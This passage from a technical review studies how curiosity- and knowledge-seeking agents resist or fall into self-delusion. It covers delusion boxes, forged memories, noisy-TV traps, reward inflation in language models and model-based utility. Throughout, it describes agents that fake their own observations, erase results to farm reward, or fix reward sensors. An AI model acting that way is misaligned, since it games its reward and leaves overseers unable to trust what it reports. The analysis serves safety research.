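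*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of this effect. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot create information. The paper argues that it can for an observer with limited computing power, and cites AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using the rules of its games and a learning algorithm. It also discusses pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a secret number, the seed, into a long series of digits. Without the seed, no observer with a realistic time limit can tell a strong generator's output from true randomness.

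An agent that programs the box with such a generator normally knows the seed, and most generators run quickly, so it could predict the output by running a copy. It could still surprise itself by using a seed it doesn't know, by using a program that the box can run but it cannot, or by choosing not to run the copy. An entropy seeker that controls its own calculations gains by predicting badly, since every digit it fails to work out is worth 3.32 bits when it appears.

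Limited computing also weakens the argument that altering an observation cannot add information, because that argument depends on the agent always being able to compute the altered version from the original. For example, an inner environment might return the product of two enormous primes, with the smaller one ending in 1 if environment A is true and in 7 if B is true. An agent that cannot factor the number learns practically nothing from it. If the box can factor it and show the last digit of the smaller prime, the agent gains 1 bit. The agent then has a good reason to use the box at every step, to do computations rather than to fake observations.

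Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that excludes apparent randomness. They consider only models that run within a time limit and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. They call the information in this model epiplexity and the unpredictable remainder time-bounded entropy. The digits of π would have high entropy and little epiplexity for a limited agent, so an agent that sought epiplexity would soon stop observing them.

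The agent would not necessarily return to the inner environment. Another example from Finzi and colleagues is Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules for a grid of cells produce moving shapes. An observer too slow to simulate the whole grid can still learn how these shapes behave. The agent could load the Game of Life into the box and study it at length without learning anything about the world outside. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data and don't discuss using it as an agent's utility.

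A designer who wants the agent to observe the world could count only information about the inner environment. Every self-contained program would then score zero, however hard its output is to predict. But the designer would have to define the inner environment's boundary in advance, while Ring and Orseau's agent does not know at first that the delusion box exists.

### Worlds missing from the agent's list

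The guarantees for the information seeker assume that the true environment is among its candidates. A limited agent can consider only a small selection of environments, which will rarely include the true one.

Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, with equal probability, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine, so the agent repeatedly becomes almost certain of one theory and then loses its confidence. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, it expects to gain 0.53 bits of information from the next toss. Over 10,000 tosses, its expected gains from all the tosses add up to about 81 bits on average, although it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. The total grows without limit, as the square root of the number of tosses.

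A strictly alternating coin is worse. The agent's belief in the first theory moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and back, and it expects to gain 0.53 and 0.21 bits of information on alternate tosses, a total of 3,700 bits over 10,000 tosses. The agent might be producing the alternation itself. If one of its actions happens to program the box to print heads and tails in turn, and none of its candidate theories includes a box, it will mistake its own program's output for information about the coin. It can then go on faking its inputs indefinitely without realising it. Entropy seekers are equally vulnerable, and would value the same tosses at 1 and 0.68 bits.

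Adding a fair coin as a third theory solves the problem in this example. Ten tosses with five heads are about 165 times as probable under a fair coin as under either of the other theories. After those tosses, an agent that started with equal belief in all three would be almost 99% sure the coin was fair, and it would soon expect to learn almost nothing from further tosses. It would wrongly classify the alternating coin as fair, but it would stop watching it.

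Longer lists don't always help, because the agent may be more complicated than anything on its list. Leike describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at each step whether to cooperate or defect. If every policy on the list cooperates up to some step and then defects, or defects as soon as the other player does, the best reply is also on the list. If the list also includes the policy of copying the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on it. So when two agents both use the longer list, it can be missing both of their policies. AIXI has the same problem, since it can't represent another AIXI.

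The main repair is a reflective oracle, introduced by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and colleagues. It answers whether a given program will print 1 with a probability above some threshold, even when the program uses the oracle. An ordinary oracle fails on a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite, but a reflective oracle may answer such queries at random. Leike showed that a limit computable reflective oracle yields a list that contains every computable policy and the agents that reason about that list.

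*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent treats itself as part of the universe it is learning about. Its predictions converge to the truth if its candidate universes include the true one, with the agent in it, and the paper proves that its universal agents meet this condition. The paper does not consider knowledge seekers, but an information seeker with the same candidates would also have the true universe among them.

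Self-prediction is less reliable without a reflective oracle. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts its whole history of actions and observations with one universal distribution. The process that generates its actions is not in its list of hypotheses, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They show that the predictor can then fail to learn an environment that only returns the agent's latest action. Normalising the distribution restores learning in deterministic environments, but the stochastic case remains open. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. They consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach, but note that it still assumes unlimited computing.

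### Forgetting and altered memories

A message that an agent sends itself is not evidence as long as the agent remembers sending it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring examine what happens when the environment can rewrite the agent's record of its history. The agent can sometimes detect a change by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But Orseau and Ring prove that this check cannot catch every change, even with unlimited computing power.

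The proof describes an environment that repeatedly lets the agent's memory grow for a fixed number of steps, deletes the later half of the new entries, and changes the last remaining observation. With ten steps per round, after 1,000 steps the agent remembers about 500 of them, and the environment has altered its memory about 100 times without the agent noticing. The agent did choose every action it remembers, given the observations recorded before that action. This method works against any agent with a fixed policy, whatever the agent seeks.

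A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could still forge the memories of reward seekers and prediction seekers an unlimited number of times. The behaviour of these agents can become predictable, which lets the environment write long false histories containing exactly the right actions. Orseau and Ring argue that the 2011 knowledge seeker can be fooled only finitely many times. If its actions were predictable, there could be two environments that differed only in their responses to actions it would never take. The agent would never tell them apart, which would contradict Orseau's proof that it learns. They present this as an argument rather than a proof because they have not ruled out that an environment could turn a genuine history into a false one without predicting anything.

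This protection probably disappears when the agent's computing power is limited. If a deterministic agent decides within a fixed time, a larger computer can run it in advance and could then forge a history with every action correct. Hibbard describes a similar arms race in computing resources between deterministic agents playing matching pennies, where each tries to predict the other.

Acting at random is one defence against an environment that resets the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring construct an environment that keeps restoring the same memory and gives a reward only when the agent does something different from before. A deterministic agent repeats itself and never gets the reward, while an agent that chooses at random between two actions gets it half the time. The same setup could permanently hide information from a deterministic knowledge-seeking agent. But an agent that acts at random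 can no longer check its record against what it would have done, and Orseau and Ring leave open how it could verify its history. Encrypting the record would not always work either, because the memory is part of the environment, which may not let the agent write to it.

The agent can also have an incentive to forget. If a designer rewards the agent for each step's information gain and adds up the rewards, an agent with an erase button can repeatedly run an experiment that yields 1 bit and erase the result. Over 100 steps, it collects 50 bits of reward but ends up knowing at most 1 bit. Adding up each step's surprise gives an entropy seeker the same incentive. Both agents avoid this if the designer scores only the final history, because erasing a result then lowers the score.

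Scoring the final history doesn't protect an agent that can write false memories. For agents that know their memories can change, Orseau and Ring define utility as a function of the memory the environment has just produced. This definition rewards a knowledge seeker for any improbable memory, true or false. An agent that wants to know a three-digit binary code could give itself a false memory of reading 101 and score 3 bits, the same as for actually reading the code. Writable memory thus allows the same self-delusion as the delusion box, and neither kind of knowledge seeker resists it.

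The information seeker can be repaired, though Orseau and Ring do not propose this method. For each candidate, the agent supposes that it is true and measures how much the final memory would raise or lower that candidate's weight. It then averages the results using its present beliefs. For honest observations, this average equals the ordinary expected information gain. If a planted memory gives 101 a weight of 0.93 and each of the other seven codes 0.01, it scores 2.4 bits when measured by how far the beliefs have moved. Its corrected score is −2.8 bits, because it would usually lower the weight of the true code. The correction works only if the agent still has sound beliefs when it plans.

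In a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) go further and define intelligence for an agent that is part of its environment. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its computing time and memory. Wyeth and Hutter say the most extreme version of this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

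### Plans that are short or sampled

The ideal agent considers every possible future up to its horizon. A limited agent looks only a few steps ahead or simulates a sample of futures. In Aslanides's gridworld, reward seekers that ran very few simulations never found the reward dispenser. In another test, planning only six steps ahead delayed an agent's self-delusion but didn't prevent it. The agent searched for the dispenser until the tile that lets it fake its rewards came within its planning range, then went straight to the tile.

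A knowledge seeker with a short planning horizon can miss the better source of information. If a library worth 3 bits is at the end of a five-step corridor, an agent that plans three steps ahead sees no value in entering the corridor, so it will prefer to test the delusion box even for 0.01 bits. Both entropy seekers and information seekers make this mistake.

One repair is for the agent to predict its own later behaviour instead of searching through every future. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent called Self-AIXI that plans one step ahead and uses a learned model of its own policy to predict the rest. A knowledge seeker built this way could enter the corridor if it expected to keep walking. But if it gave itself only a 50% chance of continuing at each of the four remaining steps, it would value the library at 3/16 of a bit, or about 0.19 bits, and would choose the gauge, which is worth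 0.29 bits. It might then never gather the experience it needs to correct its low estimate of the chance that it will continue.

Simulation can also make noise look informative to an information-seeking agent. Suppose a screen shows one of eight random symbols, with the same probabilities in environments A and B. The agent simulates the screen 40 times in each environment and compares the frequencies. These differ by chance, so the apparent information gain averages roughly 0.06 bits, although the true gain is zero. An instrument that correctly distinguishes A from B 60% of the time provides 0.03 bits, which the same method would estimate at about 0.04. The agent will therefore tend to choose the screen over the instrument. With ten times as many simulations, the screen's apparent information gain falls to about 0.006 bits.

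The agent can avoid this error if its candidates supply exact probabilities as well as samples. It can then take the ratio of each candidate's probability to the mixture's and average the logarithms of these ratios. For the static, the ratio is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 however few samples the agent takes.

The delusion box makes sampling errors more dangerous because it offers many options. Suppose the agent's estimates have a standard error of 0.1 bits and it compares 1,000 programs for the box, all of them useless. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.32 bits on average, more than the 0.29 bits that a look at the gauge is really worth. An agent that picks the highest estimate will often pick one of these programs, and searching more of the box's programs makes this more likely. The agent can protect itself by estimating the top option's value again with fresh simulations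 before it acts.

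## Do curiosity rewards computed by neural networks keep the resistance?

Engineers usually build a curious agent by training one neural network to predict observations and another, the policy, to choose actions, rather than giving the agent a list of candidate environments to plan over. The policy's reward comes from the first network's errors or uncertainty. An agent trained on this learned curiosity reward is a reward seeker whose reward is a measure of learning. Its resistance to faked inputs therefore depends on whether it can raise the reward without learning anything about the world.

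### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward pays for surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where x is the current observation, a the action, x′ the next observation and φ an encoding of it into features. This is Shannon-KSA's utility for a single step, with one network's forecast in place of the mixture. In practice they use the squared error ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖², where f is the network's prediction. A pixel that is black or white at random keeps paying 0.25 per step, because the best prediction is always 0.5. A pixel that the network can learn pays nothing once it has learned it.

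Better training would not remove this attraction. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out the exact optimal policies for a machine with an alarm that may never ring. At startup the agent must choose permanently between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display that responds to button presses with random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. However much the agent discounts the future, every optimal policy keeps the display under step-by-step versions of the Shannon and Square rewards, and finds out about the alarm under information gain.

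A designer can instead change φ so that it leaves the noise out. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent that stays curious about moving leaves forever because it cannot predict their pixels. Their method trains the features to reveal which action the agent took, and the leaves' motion doesn't help with that. However, noise that the agent switches on itself can still get into the features. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, note that a "remote control" for a noisy television defeats this method. A delusion box is like that remote control because what it shows depends on the agent's action.

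Random network distillation (RND) has a different weakness. Its reward is ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖², where f is a network with fixed random weights and f̂ is a second network trained to copy its output. The error is large when x′ looks unlike earlier observations. The formula does not include the action, so the reward for a new picture is the same whether the agent found it or wrote it. The ideal agent is protected because it gets no reward for observations it can predict, but an RND agent could know every picture in advance and still collect reward by using the box to display a new one at each step.

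### The noisy television

In the best-known test of these rewards, Burda and colleagues first trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. With action-revealing features, the agents scored more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Noise did not trap the agents in these games, so the researchers built an environment in which it would trap them.

The researchers used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. The only reward in the maze was 1, for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random.

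The television drastically slowed learning, both with action-revealing features and with the features of a random network, though with enough training some agents came to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues report these results as learning curves, averaged over three runs by default. The agents also earned a reward for the goal, so the experiment shows that noise competes with a task, but not how long noise would hold the attention of an agent that had only curiosity. The researchers also conclude that an agent that is itself the source of the randomness can reward itself without making any progress, which applies directly to the delusion box.

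*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the television a reward-hacking policy and suggests rewarding changes in the prediction error instead of its level. Suppose the error is 0.10 in the maze and 0.25 in front of the television. Ignoring discounting, the agent receives 0.15 for turning towards the screen, nothing more for watching it, and −0.15 for turning away, so it no longer gains by staying. Over a whole run, however, these rewards add up to the last error minus the first, so they can guide an agent that has another task but give an agent without one little to pursue.

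### Approximate information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, came closest to giving a neural network the information-seeking agent's utility. Their network keeps a probability distribution q over its own weights θ, and the reward is

r = task reward + η · KL[q_new(θ) ‖ q_old(θ)]

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and η sets the strength of the curiosity. The weights take the place of KL-KSA's candidate environments. If the network updated q by Bayes' rule and its assumptions about noise were right, known static would pay nothing.

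Exact updating takes too much computation, so VIME gives each weight an independent, bell-shaped distribution and replaces Bayes' rule with a single optimisation step. The reward for static then depends on how accurate the network's estimate of the noise is. For example, a learner might estimate the average brightness of a flickering screen from 100 readings with a standard deviation of 10. If it uses the correct standard deviation, the next reading changes its belief by 0.007 bits on average. If it assumes a standard deviation of 1, the average change is 0.71 bits, about a hundred times as much. Its estimate of the brightness is the same in both cases, so the extra reward doesn't reflect any extra knowledge.

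This false reward shrinks as readings accumulate, but two features of VIME could sustain it. The network trains on a queue that drops old observations, which limits how far its uncertainty can fall. Houthooft and colleagues also divide each gain by a typical gain from recent runs, because they care about relative differences. If every gain fell to a hundredth of its earlier size, the scaled rewards would stay the same. KL-KSA would then be almost indifferent between actions, but VIME would still give full-sized rewards for tiny changes in belief.

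A designer who replaces the KL divergence with a similar-looking measure can also lose the guarantee that altering an observation never helps. Viteri and colleagues compare KL with other measures of how far beliefs move, including the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In one of their examples there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The absolute measure gives a reward of 1.875 for the first option and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the second, whereas information gain gives 4 bits and 3 bits. An agent rewarded by the absolute measure would therefore get more reward from a delusion box that revealed an answer piece by piece and withheld the last piece.

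Another approach rewards an observation according to how far it moves the network's estimate of the hidden state of its surroundings. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) tested this on a simulated duck in mazes where the walls near the worse exits changed colour at random. It resisted this noise better than rewards based on prediction error did. However, the noise was in what the duck saw. If the hidden state itself included something random, such as the result of a die, every roll could move the estimate and earn a reward.

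### Disagreement between models

In 2019 Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed training several networks on the same task and rewarding the agent where their predictions differ. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write this reward as

r = Varᵢ[fᵢ(s, a)]

where fᵢ is the prediction of network i for action a in situation s. It corresponds to the second of two parts into which one can split the uncertainty of the combined forecast:

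total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' predictions

Disagreement between the networks is the total variance of the prediction minus the average variance within each model. KL-KSA's information gain is the same subtraction with entropy in place of variance. If each network has seen its own 100 flips of a random pixel, their predictions are all close to 0.5, and the variance between them is only 0.0025.

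Even when the networks' uncertainty is accurate, disagreement is not the same as information. If the predictions and the noise both follow bell curves, with variance V between the models and noise variance σ², the information gain from one reading is

IG = ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²)

With V = 1, a reading gives 0.5 bits of information if σ² is 1 and 0.007 bits if σ² is 100. A reward based on raw disagreement is 1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to choose the less noisy instrument. One of the rewards in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) accounts for the noise by comparing the networks' full predicted distributions instead of just their means.

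The larger problem is calibration, because disagreement measures what the agent has yet to learn only if the networks' predictions vary exactly as much as the evidence leaves uncertain. Networks with the same design and data can agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent then has no reason to check it. They can also disagree about an unfamiliar picture that offers nothing to learn. Since each network takes the current picture as part of its input, a screen that never repeats itself can keep them disagreeing. *BAMDP Shaping* makes a similar point about one variant of curiosity, with which an agent would ignore a television flipping between a few preset images but could watch an endless series of new ones forever.

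Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) uses disagreement to plan ahead. It trains the policy on futures that a learned model generates, so the agent can head for situations where it expects the networks to disagree. This brings it closer to the ideal agent, but gives it more chances to find places where the networks disagree for no good reason. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the same kind of reward to simulated driving. Its networks predict a compressed description of the scene, consisting of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The training procedure keeps these networks from altering the description, so that their disagreement still reflects uncertainty. Compression can remove noise before any network has to predict it, if the encoder treats it as noise.

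### Learning progress

In a 1991 version of Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, the reward is the improvement in the agent's predictions:

r = error before an update − error after it

Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure this. Part of the difficulty is choosing which observation to measure the errors on. Suppose a simple predictor moves a tenth of the way towards each value it sees, and its errors before and after each update are both measured on the observation it has just trained on. A random pixel then yields an average "improvement" of 0.05 on every visit, even though the predictor gets no better at predicting the pixel's next value. A learnable pixel yields 0.05 at first and only 0.006 after twenty visits.

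Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, replace the second error with an estimate of the error that no amount of training would remove. A separate network, the critic, learns this estimate from errors measured just after each update, and the reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. They tested it on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell on one half always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell on the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the prediction network's average error on the learnable half. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs:

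| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 |
| RND applied to the pictures | 6.84 ± 0.21 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 ± 0.79 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 ± 0.38 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 ± 0.11 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 ± 0.08 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 |

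Predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07 on any picture, so the agent that sought prediction errors learned nothing useful about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did much better, but worse than moving at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to the noise in a measurement based on a single observation. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps, long before the prediction network had learned the pictures. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent with the critic spent 71% of its time on the learnable half. The test was small and did not include disagreement between several models.

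Hou and colleagues solve the measurement problem by measuring the current model's error on an observation it has not yet trained on. A second network estimates what the error would have been before the latest update, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two errors. Static produces no reward on average, because the update has not helped the model predict what comes next. In a test on images of handwritten digits, this reward fell to zero after about 150 steps for both a predictable and a random sequence. An earlier noise-resistant method needed about 400 steps and gave the two sequences different rewards in the meantime.

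They also compared methods in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, averaging over ten runs. Learning progress scored best in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 places when a wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered situations did slightly better than learning progress, reaching 1,276.

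A test with a simulated car in a valley gives a clearer picture of what this resistance costs. One version had an extra action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of its position and speed. The figures are the percentage of possible situations that the agent visited, over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
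| Disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Prediction error, action-revealing features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Disagreement covered much more than learning progress in the version without noise, but their 6-point difference in the noisy version is too small to separate the two methods with so few runs. Prediction error's coverage clearly fell, from 91% without noise to 13% with it.

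Hou and colleagues support their method with a theorem that connects it to information gain. They assume bell-shaped noise and a particular relation between the model's error and the probability of the data. With a positive constant c, they prove that

r ≥ IG/c

and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, under a further condition. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that. It guarantees a reward for learning, and says nothing about how large the reward can be when the agent has learned very little. An agent looking for cheap reward would exploit exactly that gap.

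The agent can also exploit the network's forgetting. Suppose the network can remember only one of two pictures, A and B, at a time. Whenever the agent switches from one to the other, the error on the new picture is 1 before training and 0 afterwards. The reward for one-step progress is therefore 1 at every switch, although after a thousand switches the network still knows only one picture. The critic would not prevent this, because it learns from the errors just after each update, which are all 0. Forgetting has the same effect here as the erase button in the earlier example of an agent rewarded for each step's gain.

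### A learner that can write its own observations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed more realistic versions of the delusion box as an experiment and noted that one could easily attach a box to any reinforcement learning environment. No test of this kind with a curiosity-driven learner seems to have been published. The closest are the tests by Hou and colleagues in which an action replaces the true observation with a random image or random numbers. The learner in those tests can blind itself but can't choose what it sees instead, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent writes the program that produces its observations.

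The formulas suggest that, for a learner with a real delusion box, a program that always prints the same star would soon stop producing any of these rewards, because the networks would learn to predict the star. A random program would keep producing reward based on prediction error, but should produce little based on learning progress or well-calibrated disagreement.

A long series of different but learnable pictures is harder to resist. KL-KSA can work out what each program prints before running it, but a neural network has to learn this from examples, even when the agent itself wrote the program. If the box accepts a thousand programs, and the network needs twenty viewings to learn what each one prints, the agent can collect rewards for 20,000 steps by learning its own pictures. The rewards would run out sooner if the network learned the general rule connecting programs to pictures, and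 might never run out if the agent could keep writing more complicated programs. An agent rewarded for disagreement or learning progress would therefore resist self-written inputs only once its network could predict them, while KL-KSA resists them as soon as it knows how the box works.

### "Information gain" in language models

Several recent methods train language models on rewards that their designers call curiosity or information gain. The names cover quite different quantities.

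Some of these rewards measure only the model's own output. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) criticises CDE, a method that adds a bonus for a response's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words. A model can raise this bonus by phrasing things oddly, without observing anything. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists other rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answer, including agreement with the majority of the model's own answers and measures based on the entropy of its output. A reward for agreement or low entropy resembles the prediction seeker's utility, since a model that always gives the same answer scores perfectly whether or not that answer is true. Africa and Ting observed similar reward inflation in a model whose reward was the grade it gave itself.

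Other methods compare the model's work with an answer that the trainer already has. *InfoMem* (2026) trains a model that reads a long text in pieces and keeps notes. Its reward is

r = (1/|y*|) · [log P(y* | x, M) − log P(y* | x, no notes)]

where x is the question, M the final notes, y* the correct answer and |y*| its length. Suppose the answer is a single token. Notes that raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.8 earn 2 bits, and notes that lower it to 0.05 lose 2 bits. Convincing itself of something false therefore costs the model reward. *InfoMem* also pays this reward only when the final answer is correct. But the formula measures confidence in a known answer, so notes that state a lucky guess can earn as much as notes that record the evidence.

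*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards search results for overlapping with the correct answer. One version of the score depends only on whether the answer appears in the retrieved text. A page listing every year of a century would meet that condition for any question about a date in that century, without indicating which year is right. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines information gain as a reduction in uncertainty about the answer, but trains on a separate reward that uses the correct answer. It also warns that misleading documents can make a model more uncertain.

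In *InfoAgent* (2025), a search agent received a bonus for how much of the relevant material it retrieved. With a bonus weight of 0.9, the reward stayed about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, partly because failed attempts also received the bonus. Increasing the weight did not improve the agent's final performance. The agent did not fake the retrieval that the bonus was meant to encourage, but its reward rose without it getting better at its task.

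A few systems reward something closer to knowledge of the world. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings, revises them after each observation and chooses actions by how well the hypotheses predict the results. Prediction error worked best as its reward, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate, so the most successful version was entropy-seeking. Another system, AutoDiscovery, records a language model's stated belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the change. This is nearer to KL-KSA and, like KL-KSA, rewards the change whether or not the new belief is true. It also relies on the model's stated beliefs being well calibrated. If an agent of this kind wrote its own analysis code, a bug that produced a startling result could earn as much reward as a discovery.

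## Is knowledge the only goal that resists self-delusion?

Orseau told MIRI that knowledge seeking "may be the only non-trivial utility function" that an agent cannot falsify, though he said he was not completely sure. He offered no proof and did not define "non-trivial".

Some other goals also resist self-delusion, but for uninteresting reasons. No agent can raise a constant utility. The delusion box also cannot raise a utility that depends only on the agent's actions, because the box changes observations and leaves the record of actions alone. Everitt and colleagues use this record in a general construction. If some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, a designer can reward the agent for as long as its history matches that policy, and no longer. In one of their grid worlds, the agent would earn reward for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. They point out that programming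 the policy directly would usually be easier. A more useful goal would resist self-delusion while leaving the agent to work out how to achieve it.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard objected that knowledge seekers have very specialised utility and horizon functions, while he wanted a method that would suit the variety of agents people might design. His alternative is model-based utility. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes its utility from the state of the modelled world instead of from its observations. The model is the single program q that best explains the history h:

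q = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q)

The utility is an average over the internal states z that this program may have passed through:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The designer cannot write u_q in full beforehand, because the agent has not yet learned the model. The designer instead supplies a specification, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent looks for the part of its model that matches it. Until a set time step, the agent uses a training utility that makes it learn about its environment, and then it switches to the model-based utility.

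One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a switch that holds its position for four steps and then takes a random position. At each step, the agent guesses the switch's next position and gets utility 1 if it is right. It can turn on a delusion box that shows it any position it chooses. An agent that watches the switch is always right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. If the utility compared each guess with the observation instead of the modelled switch, the agent could make the box display its own guess and score 1 every time.

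Hibbard compares watching with only one alternative, using the box permanently. But the agent needs to look only once after each change to know the position for the next three guesses, so it could fake its other observations without losing utility. He also acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Model-based utility removes the reward for faking, but the agent keeps watching only if it needs the information.

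### What the two kinds of agent have in common

Orseau explained that a knowledge-seeking agent resists self-delusion because it already knows whatever it would introduce into its own observations. The same explanation applies to an agent with a different goal if it judges success by its beliefs about the world.

Suppose an agent wants environment A to be the true one, and its utility is its final belief in A. Its belief starts at 0.5, and it can read the earlier gauge, which shows 1, 2 or 3. After a genuine reading, its belief will be 0.86, 0.5 or 0.14, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, so the average is still 0.5. If the agent programs the box to show 1, it knows the reading is fake and its belief stays at 0.5. No program can raise the average, because under Bayes' rule the expected belief after an observation equals the belief before it.

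Faking the reading neither helps nor hurts this agent. But if it must also bet on A or B, and gets utility 1 for a correct bet, it has a reason not to tamper with the gauge. It would win with probability 0.75 after a genuine reading and 0.5 after a fake one. Unlike a knowledge seeker, it values the reading only because it improves the bet.

Taken literally, Orseau's conjecture is too narrow. If an agent's beliefs account for its own tampering, it cannot expect to achieve any goal that depends only on the inner environment by deluding itself. Knowledge is unusual in a more limited way, because the designer does not have to specify anything in the world for the agent to care about.

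Model-based utility can fail to pick out the right thing. Hibbard acknowledges that the specification may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He presents two worked examples but no general proof. The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) describes an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. He considers such failures much simpler than wireheading.

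Basing utility on the state of the world is not enough to prevent self-delusion if that state includes the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a utility function that assigns each state the reward the agent's sensor would report in it. An agent with this function evaluates states of the world, as Hibbard recommends, but it most prefers those in which it has fixed the sensor at the maximum reward.

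### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed that the agent learn its goal instead of receiving a complete one from the designer. As Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what it has observed. It values a history by the average

Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

The designer must supply the rule that turns observations into probabilities. If the agent can influence the observations, it may also be able to influence which goal it appears to have.

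Everitt and Hutter show how this can happen with a chess-playing agent that learns its goal from a reward signal. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and probability 1/3 to one under which losing is worth +1. Both functions give 0 to a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose while setting its reward sensor to show 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is consistent only with the second function, so the agent would become certain that this function is correct and value its defeat at 1. Staying in the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent chooses to lose.

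The agent makes this mistake because it treats a reading that it set itself as evidence. If it allowed for the altered sensor, its beliefs would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing would be worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

Everitt and Hutter consider building the agent this way but fear it would usually be too hard. The designer would have to specify how the sensor behaves in every state, and the agent may represent states in a form nobody can read, as a neural network does.

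Everitt and Hutter's own method, value reinforcement learning, restricts the agent's actions instead. The agent predicts its reward from its model of the world, which includes the sensor, and separately from its beliefs about the utility functions. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result. If the agent loses and fixes the sensor at 1, its world model gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but its beliefs about the utility functions give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. Everitt and Hutter prove that the expected value of a permitted action depends only on the resulting states and the agent's current beliefs about the utility functions, so the agent cannot gain by manipulating the reward.

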